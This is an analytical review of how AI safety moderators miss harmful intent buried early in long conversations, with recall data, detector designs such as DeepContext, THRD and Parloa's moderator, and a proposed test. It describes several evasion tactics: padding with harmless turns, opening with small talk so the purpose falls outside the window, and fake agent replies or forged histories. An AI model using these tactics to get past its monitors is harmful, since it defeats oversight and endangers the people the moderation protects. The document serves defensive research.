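In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how well moderators find a harmful text inside a longer harmless one. With real chats as the harmless text, the average recall of six moderators fell from 68.7% for inputs of about 250 words to 27.3% for inputs of about 32,000 words. More than half of the fall occurred by the lengths that ordinary conversations reach. Each length had only about 50 harmful texts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of 41 percentage points is too large to attribute to chance.

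Here the harmful text is always in view and there is no target model, so the loss comes from the moderator. To check whether length alone was responsible, Chen and colleagues filled some inputs with repeated copies of the harmful text. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% with these copies and from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia articles, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. The loss with Wikipedia text also varied widely between moderators. Recall fell from 84% to 69% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and from 66% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

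These harmful texts were recognisable on their own. The man's statement is harder to catch because the moderator has to find it and connect it to a question that looks harmless, so recall for buried purposes could be lower than these figures. Even 27% recall is better than leaving the statement outside the window, but an operator who widens the window should also check that the moderator still catches harm in the latest turns.

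### Whether the target model still uses the early turns

*CURATe* (2024) describes a test structured much like burying, except that the user means no harm. The user first mentions a personal constraint that matters for their safety, along with some unrelated facts. The user then asks three trivia questions, followed by whether the assistant would recommend an activity that is risky for someone with that constraint. An assistant that has lost track of the first message may recommend it.

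The test has no moderator, so it isolates what the target model does with the early turn. But it always uses three trivia questions, so it can't show how the answer changes as the gap grows. Before the final question, most versions also add a turn in which people close to the user want something that conflicts with the constraint. A worse answer in those versions could come from this social pressure rather than the extra distance.

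Even without padding, models differ greatly in this ability. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 195 everyday conversations of three or four user messages, many with photos, in which an earlier message or photo makes a later, ordinary request risky. For example, a user puts raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it, without saying whether the board has been washed. Claude Opus 5.5 handled the risk properly in 92.7% of conversations, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, did so in 2.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, which may have raised its own score, but GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same.

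Deng and colleagues then put all the user's messages and photos into a single request. This raised the success rate by up to 6.5 percentage points for some models and lowered it by up to 10.8 for others. Dividing the conversation into turns was therefore not a consistent obstacle, at least in conversations this short. Some models seem to have trouble connecting the facts even when the facts are close together.

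That could be a problem for full-history scoring, since many moderators are small models. If a small moderator is much worse at connecting early and late turns than the large assistant it protects, the assistant may still use the man's statement in its replies when the moderator's score no longer reflects it. Burying the statement could then work even though both models process the whole conversation. Deng and colleagues didn't test moderators, and part of the difficulty was reading the photos, but the two smallest models stayed below 10% even when written descriptions replaced the photos.

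Some attacks don't need their early turns. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* reports that, in attacks of up to five turns, about half of the user's queries were enough on average to make the same progress. A recent-turn moderator may then have all the user text that the attack depends on, which gives it a fair chance of recognising the attack.

This gives only limited support for short windows. The researchers didn't test a moderator, and attacks of five turns would fit inside many windows anyway. The average also includes attacks that needed more of their history than others, and those are the ones relevant to burying earlier turns. The surplus queries may also have helped the attacker find the later ones.

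### The missing experiment

No published study appears to move an early statement from inside a moderator's window to outside it while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed. Researchers have added harmless text to the input of a defence that has no window, and to the input of moderators tested without a target model. They have also tested target models without a moderator. A company could combine these tests in one experiment on its own system, where it already knows how much the window covers and can run the moderator without involving real users.

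The experiment would start with pairs of conversations. In one version, the man's statement stays as it is. In the other, he writes a message of the same length saying that his daughter is coming to live with him and that her mother has agreed. Every later turn is identical. The moderator gets a pair right only if it flags the first version and passes the second, so it can't score well by flagging every question about schools.

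*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) used pairs like this to test AI agents that do office work. The agent gets the same task in both versions, but company records permit the action in one and forbid it in the other. Across 12 models, agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of runs and completed the permitted one in 90.4%, but they got both right in only 79.1% of pairs. Either of the first two figures alone would overstate the agents' reliability.

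In a smaller study, they also removed the record that settled whether the action was allowed. Agents then took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the record clearly forbade it. Four privacy tasks accounted for most of these cases, and without them the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These agents could look for the missing record. A recent-turn moderator is in a worse position because nothing in its five turns indicates that an important statement came before them.

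#### Varying the distance

The tester would next vary the distance between the statement and the question by moving some of the small talk in front of the statement. All fifteen turns would stay (the statement, the assistant's reply to it, twelve turns of small talk and the question), with the reply always directly after the statement. The statement could then come at turn 1, 5, 9 or 13. Adding more small talk between the statement and the question would also make the conversation longer, and length alone can affect a moderator.

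Zhao and Lin's results show why this control is worth using. In their original benchmark, agents were 8.6 percentage points less safe on the same items when they had to combine several pieces of evidence than when one look-up was enough. But the tasks also differed in content and turn structure, and two more controlled comparisons didn't detect the difference. Zhao and Lin define distance as the number of steps needed to reach the evidence, but a comparison of long and short conversations could mislead in the same way.

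The small talk should vary too, in case the result depends on its topic, such as recipes or football. When Zhao and Lin changed irrelevant names, identifiers and the order of records, the average share of correct pairs fell by only one percentage point. A similar check would show whether a moderator reacts to the statement or to incidental details.

The tester would score every conversation twice with the same moderator, once with its usual window and once with the full history. When the statement is outside the window, the moderator receives the same text for both versions of a pair, so it can get the pair right only through random variation.

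The full-history results would show how much that limitation reduces accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full-history moderator gets 60% of pairs right with the statement at turn 13 and 40% with it at turn 1. The statement is in view both times, so the 20-point fall comes from the greater distance. An operator using the short window would also lose the 40% that the full-history moderator still gets right at turn 1. If that share were close to zero, keeping the old turns would achieve little with that moderator. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures.

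#### Recording the verdict and the answer

The target model should respond to every final question, even those the moderator would have blocked, so that its response to the man can be compared with its response in the harmless version. It might refuse, give advice that draws on his statement, or give the same general advice in both versions, in which case the statement added nothing. A buried purpose has shaped a harmful answer only if the advice draws on the statement and the moderator passes it.

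For the main comparison, the tester should fix the assistant's earlier replies so that the two versions stay identical after the statement. The tester could then repeat the experiment with the target model writing its own replies. That would be closer to live use, where a later reply might mention the man's purpose and bring it back into the moderator's window.

The moderator's score at every turn is also worth recording. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) proposes counting a flag on an AI agent as early if it comes before the agent commits to anything harmful, and late if it comes after the agent has carried out the harmful goal. Applied to an assistant, this rule would count a flag on the man's first message as early, since the assistant hasn't done anything yet. But with a short window, the moderator may never score his statement again.

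#### Harmless conversations and sample size

The harmless half of each pair tests whether the moderator can tell two uses of the same question apart. To measure how often the moderator interrupts ordinary users, the experiment also needs unrelated harmless conversations of the same length, preferably real ones. Dai and colleagues found no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks, but they didn't report results for harmless tasks with padding, so their results don't show whether padding makes ReDiR refuse harmless requests more often.

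The experiment would also need more than 30 conversations. Even if moving the statement from turn 13 to turn 1 only changed the full-history moderator's answers from right to wrong, at least six pairs would have to change before a standard statistical test could rule out chance at the 5% level. If the move affects one pair in ten, a tester would need 60 pairs to expect six changes, and considerably more to be fairly sure of seeing them.

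## Designs that keep early turns in reach

A moderator judging turn 15 needs something from turn 1 to connect the question about the school with the man's first message. It could have the message itself, a shortened version, or a score from an earlier check. Researchers have tested several designs that keep one of these, but on other kinds of attack, so we can only infer how each would handle the former-partner conversation from how it works.

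### Scanning the whole text in pieces

The sliding scan in *HaloGuard 1.0* uses overlapping windows and flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. In one example setting, each window holds 1,024 tokens and starts 512 tokens after the previous one, so any passage of up to 512 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

The overlap also makes the classifier read most of the text twice. A 10,000-token conversation takes 19 windows at this setting. With windows of 4,096 tokens and a step of 2,048, it takes about four. However, the researchers trained the classifier on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so it might be less accurate on the larger windows.

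False alarms are a bigger concern, because every window is another chance for one. At the smaller HaloGuard model's 4.3% false-positive rate on single prompts, 57% of harmless 10,000-token conversations would trigger at least one false alarm if the 19 verdicts were independent. The real figure would be lower because the windows overlap, but an operator would probably need a higher threshold for the scan than for single prompts. The benchmarks don't settle this, because they test the classifier on prompts and don't measure the scan.

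*HaloGuard 1.0* also claims that the scan catches harm spread across a long text, but it can do so only if the pieces fit in one window. At 250 tokens per turn, a 1,024-token window holds about four turns, so the man's statement and his question would never appear in the same window.

### Reading the full history more cheaply

Full-history scoring doesn't have this gap, and prefix caching can make it affordable. But a moderator that has all the text may still use it badly. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the last five turns or the whole conversation, using their 210 jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

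| Moderator | Last five turns | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.42 |

None of them did better with the full history. The researchers attribute this to dilution, which fits LongGuard's finding that recall falls as harmless text is added. But F1 combines missed attacks with false alarms, and they don't report the two separately for each input, so the extra text may have caused more false alarms rather than more missed attacks. Half of the jailbreaks were no longer than seven turns, so the window already held most of a typical attack. The result is a good reason not to assume that more history helps, but it may not hold for attacks whose main evidence lies outside the last five turns.

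#### Encoding each turn separately

A detector built to relate turns to one another may do better. The one in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers*, by researchers at the security company Zscaler, encodes each turn separately before comparing them. On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 of 0.939. The researchers compared it with general-purpose models, including an earlier Claude model, and with a version that simply averages the encoded turns:

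| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, latest 4 turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, majority of three verdicts | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler's detector, averaging the turns | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Zscaler's detector, relating the turns | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Llama gained almost nothing from the full conversation, although its instructions also differed between the two settings. Replacing the average with a component that relates the turns raised the recall of Zscaler's detector by more than 16 percentage points and reduced its false alarms. Both versions use the same type of encoder and the same training data, so this is fairly direct evidence that how a detector combines turns matters.

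The detector's lead over Claude is harder to interpret. Even the averaging version, which is far smaller, comes within three points of Claude's recall. This suggests much of the detector's advantage comes from training on similar conversations. The researchers removed duplicates from the test set, but many of the remaining conversations come from the same collections as the training data.

The design could also require little compute in live use. The encoder processes each turn independently, so a system could store the encodings of earlier turns and encode only the new one. Unlike prefix caching, this would still work after the oldest turns dropped out. This follows from how the encoder works, but the researchers don't test such a system.

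The detector still keeps only the latest 24 turns. If the former-partner conversation ran to 30 turns and the man asked his question in the last one, the detector would have only turns 7 to 30. Raising the limit would require more training, because the model has learned position markers for only 24 turns.

Even with turn 1 in view, the detector might pass the question. In its training data, a conversation counts as a jailbreak only if the assistant produced harmful content. General advice about finding a child's school may not qualify, so training gave the detector little signal that such a question can be dangerous. The detector also puts relatively more attention on later turns in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, by a factor of up to 16 in one measure. That suits attacks that escalate, but a buried purpose is at the beginning. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies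 on, so this pattern doesn't prove that the detector would miss buried purposes, but it is a reason to test for that.

#### Keeping only the user's messages

Kim's *Defensive M2S*, which drops the assistant's replies, would leave only six messages between the man's statement and his question. If long replies cause most of the dilution, dropping them should make the two easier to connect. Kim didn't test the method on buried purposes.

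The method's best result depends heavily on formatting. Kim trained three moderators on each of three list formats. Qwen3Guard with a bulleted list caught 93.8% of the attacks in a benchmark of 2,037 while reading 94.6% fewer tokens. With the same messages in a numbered list, it caught 33.6%. When Kim trained it on all three formats together, it caught 31.4% with bullets. Another moderator, Nemotron, caught 99.0% of the attacks with full conversations and 87.8% with its best list format.

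Kim gives no false-positive rate for that benchmark, so some of the 93.8% may come from flagging too readily. In a smaller test of 195 conversations, Llama Guard with a bulleted list had a recall of 98.0% and a false-positive rate of about 1%, but with the same format it caught only about a quarter of the attacks in the larger benchmark. An operator would have to test the exact combination of moderator and format on its own kind of traffic before relying on it.

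Deleting the assistant's replies can also hide the user's purpose. Suppose the man had written only that his daughter had moved away, the assistant had asked whether her mother was trying to escape him, and he had answered "yes". The list would keep his "yes" but not the question that gave it meaning.

### Carrying a score or a learned state

A system can also discard the old text and keep only a running score. Suppose, with invented figures, that at each new user message it multiplies the running score by 0.8, adds the new message's own score, and flags any total of 0.6 or more. The man's statement scores 0.5 and his question scores 0.2. If he asked the question right after the statement, the total would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the system would flag it.

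In the actual conversation, he sends six harmless messages in between. If each scores zero, the statement contributes only 0.5 × 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.1, by the time he asks about the school. The total is about 0.3, so the question passes, whether or not he sent the harmless messages to lower the score.

Slower decay would catch him, since a factor of 0.98 instead of 0.8 would bring the total to about 0.63. But harmless messages won't all score zero. If they average 0.02, the total in an ordinary conversation climbs toward 0.02 / (1 − 0.98) = 1 and passes 0.6 at the 46th user message, so the system would eventually flag anyone who talked for long enough.

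Users can't escape a permanent flag by continuing the conversation, but the flag also stays on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a mother writes in her first message that her former partner has taken their daughter and disappeared. If that triggers a permanent flag, it will count against her when she later asks about schools or even a phone contract. The flag records only that something seemed wrong, so a later check can't determine whether it is relevant to the new message.

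Keeping the flagged sentence would be fairer, because the moderator could read it next to the new question. This would add perhaps a few dozen tokens to each check. But if the man's first message didn't look suspicious when it arrived, there would be no flagged sentence to keep. A running summary could still preserve the message if it included the right detail.

#### Learning what to remember

Instead of a fixed rate of decay, *DeepContext*, the detector by Albrethsen and colleagues, learns what to forget. It encodes each user message and feeds the result to a recurrent network, which keeps a state of 2,048 numbers in each of its three layers and updates it at every message. A classifier then uses the state together with the newest message. Each number in the state changes according to

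new value = (1 − *z*) × old value + *z* × candidate value.

The network calculates the candidate value and *z*, which is between 0 and 1, from the new message and the old state. A *z* near 0 leaves the old value almost unchanged, and a *z* near 1 replaces almost all of it with the candidate value. If *z* were 0.2 at each of the seven user messages after the man's statement, 21% of the original value would remain, as with the 0.8 decay. But a network that had learned to retain such statements could keep *z* near 0 and lose very little.

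The detector had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of the nine other moderators in the test. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its flags were correct, which works out to false alarms on about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. Each turn took 19 milliseconds on average, and this shouldn't grow much as conversations get longer, since the network doesn't reread old messages.

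The test was not fully independent of the detector's training, which used other conversations from some of the same collections. The harmless conversations were also shorter than the jailbreaks, with a median of four turns compared with seven, and a network that updates its state at every message could use length as a clue.

The researchers didn't measure how long the state preserves a purpose through harmless talk. Successful detections came after 4.24 turns on average, so many needed only a short memory. In the former-partner conversation, the state would have to keep the statement through six unrelated messages, before anything had shown why the statement mattered.

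#### Letting the newest message set the weight of the past

In *THRD*, the defence by Ma and colleagues, the influence of earlier turns depends on how risky the newest message looks, not on how much time has passed. Its basic score is

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*,

where *R* is the risk of the newest message from 1 to 5, and *H* combines two verdicts from the previous turn, one on the conversation so far and one on the assistant's answer. The defence then adds a penalty if the score has been rising. When *R* is 1, *H* counts in full, and when *R* is 5, it doesn't count at all.

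This design helps detect a purpose hidden in earlier turns, because history matters most when the new message looks harmless. A user also can't wait for the score to fall, because one component rereads the whole conversation at every turn. This rereading is the main reason the defence is slow, taking about 15 seconds per turn with one target model and 22 with the other on a single consumer graphics card.

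The defence could still miss the man's question because of when it reads the history. As the formula is written, the history verdict it uses at turn 15 dates from his previous message, before he asked about the school. If that verdict was "safe" and the assistant's last answer raised no concern, *H* is zero. With an *R* of 1, the basic score is also 1, and the defence answers normally at scores up to 2. It could catch his next message, once it had read the statement and the question together, but he would already have the answer. Using an up-to-date history verdict would fix this, but every answer would have to wait for the slowest component.

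That component seems to depend less on the order of messages than on their content. When the researchers shuffled the history before giving it to the defence, the success rate of one kind of attack rose only from 0.7% to 1.3% with one target model and from 0.8% to 1.2% with the other. This is mildly encouraging for designs that keep a few important early messages without the surrounding ones.

### Reading the full transcript only sometimes

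An operator could check the recent window at each turn and read the whole transcript only when that check finds something suspicious. In the earlier 40-turn example, a 5-turn window takes 47,500 tokens without caching. If the check triggers a full reading on one turn in twenty, spread evenly over the conversation, that adds about 10,250 tokens, for a total of about 57,750. Reading everything at every turn takes 205,000, although caching can make that cheaper than either the window alone or the two-step design.

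Like any recent-turn moderator, the lightweight check misses the earlier turns, so the question about the school does not trigger a request for the transcript. The second reader might detect the danger immediately, but it never receives the conversation.

Using a larger model for the second reading doesn't solve this unless that model also gets more of the conversation. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests running its small classifier on every request and sending uncertain prompts to a version five times the size. Even for ordinary prompts, the benefit is unclear, because the small version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts, while the larger one missed 7.7% according to one table and 9.6% according to another.

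The decision to escalate therefore needs information from outside the window. A learned state like *DeepContext*'s could provide it with little computation. The threshold could be lower than for blocking a user, because a false alarm would only lead to more reading. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest other mild responses to a rising score, such as limiting the assistant's access to sensitive databases or asking a person to check.

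A moderator could also escalate by type of question, though this hasn't been tested yet. Asking how to find a child's school isn't suspicious in itself, but whether it is safe to answer depends on who is asking and why. A moderator with a 1-turn window could recognise questions of this type and request the full transcript each time. That would bring turn 1 into view even if it had raised no suspicion. The method would fail for types of question the operator hadn't thought to include.

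Random full readings need no trigger. If the operator reads the whole transcript at a random 10% of turns, and the reader recognises 60% of the buried purposes it sees, the chance of catching any one dangerous question is only 6%. If someone asks ten such questions in separate conversations and the checks are independent, the chance of catching at least one is about 46%.

Reading the full history at randomly chosen turns may be more useful for measurement. An operator could compare the verdicts based on the full history with those based on the window at the same turns to estimate how much harm the window misses in real use. People would have to review the disagreements, because the full-history verdicts can also be wrong.

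### Reading alongside the answer or after it

A moderator can read the whole conversation at every turn without making the user wait. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes one that does this while the target model writes its answer. It protects phone agents made by Parloa, Luque Pérez's employer. If the moderator finishes before the model does, the caller notices no delay. If it can't reach a verdict after three attempts, which can take up to nine seconds, the system blocks the answer.

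According to Parloa's own measurements, half of the checks finished within 284 milliseconds and 95% within 369, while the target model usually takes one to three seconds. The company timed only 20 requests, so the 95% figure depends on the slowest one or two, and Luque Pérez doesn't say how long the conversations were. The moderator uses gpt-4.1-mini, which had a median response time of 1.5 seconds in OpenAI's jailbreak benchmark. Parloa's reserved computing capacity may partly explain why its checks were faster.

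Parloa first passed the conversation to the moderator as a live chat, but the moderator sometimes began to act as the agent instead of judging it. Putting everything in a single message cut the delay by 46%. The company also replaced raw tool output with short notes of what had happened, which removed about 40% of the tokens and halved the median delay.

Parloa's main example shows another reason to keep early turns. A caller claims that a supervisor has already verified their identity and asks for the Social Security number on file. To reject the claim, the moderator must confirm that no verification took place. It can't do this if it sees only recent turns, because the verification could have happened earlier in the call.

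Callers in Parloa's tests also wrote fake agent replies into their own messages. The software therefore marks all the caller's words as untrusted and all the system's output as trusted, and it disables any markup in the caller's text. This layout raised detection of one group of such attacks in the tests by 11.6 percentage points compared with a plain format. It could also help against a forged history, but only if the operator's own server decides which turns to trust.

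Parloa reports catching 91.2% of attacks across 1,803 test conversations, with 97.4% of flags correct and 4.7% of legitimate callers wrongly flagged. Those figures imply about two-thirds of the test conversations were attacks. If only one real caller in a hundred were an attacker, about 16% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

A moderator run this way would have both the man's statement and his question before he received an answer, but it would still have to connect them. Parloa's moderator looks mainly for manipulation and attempts to extract private data from the company, so it might have no category for an ordinary answer that some people could use to cause harm.

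Reading the conversation afterwards uses far fewer tokens. One full reading at the end of the 40-turn conversation takes 10,000 tokens, the same as running a 1-turn window throughout. Reading everything so far after every tenth turn takes 25,000. The man could get his answer before the next reading, but the operator could still refuse his follow-up questions or suspend his account. A delay of a few turns matters less when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because most of the task would still be unfinished.

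### Choosing what both models read

A simple change to a recent-turn window is to add the first few turns. With the first two turns and the last five, the moderator would have the man's statement, the assistant's reply and turns 11 to 15. At 250 tokens per turn, this adds no more than 500 tokens to each check, however long the conversation gets. It should work well for people who explain their situation at the start. An attacker who knew the rule could open with small talk and state the purpose later. Any fixed choice of turns has the same weakness.

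If the target model receives only text that the moderator also receives, no statement can influence the answer without being moderated, wherever it appears in the conversation. Every truncation applied to the moderator's input must also apply to the target model's. An assistant behind Zscaler's detector, for example, would get only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each. If the operator matched only the number of turns, the end of a long message could still reach the target model without moderation.

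An operator can let the moderator and the target model see the same turns by lengthening the moderator's input or shortening the target model's. Shortening saves computing on both models but makes the assistant worse for all users. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in turn 1 could get a recipe with nuts in turn 30. Shortening also wouldn't protect the man's former partner, because the target model would no longer see the turns that gave it a reason to refuse.

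A weaker rule would require only that a moderator has read every turn at some point before the target model uses it. In a live conversation, a recent-turn moderator that runs at every turn already meets this rule. When a user's device sends a whole history, the moderator would have to read every turn for which the server has no earlier verdict. That would catch an openly harmful message anywhere in the history, but the man's first message could still pass.
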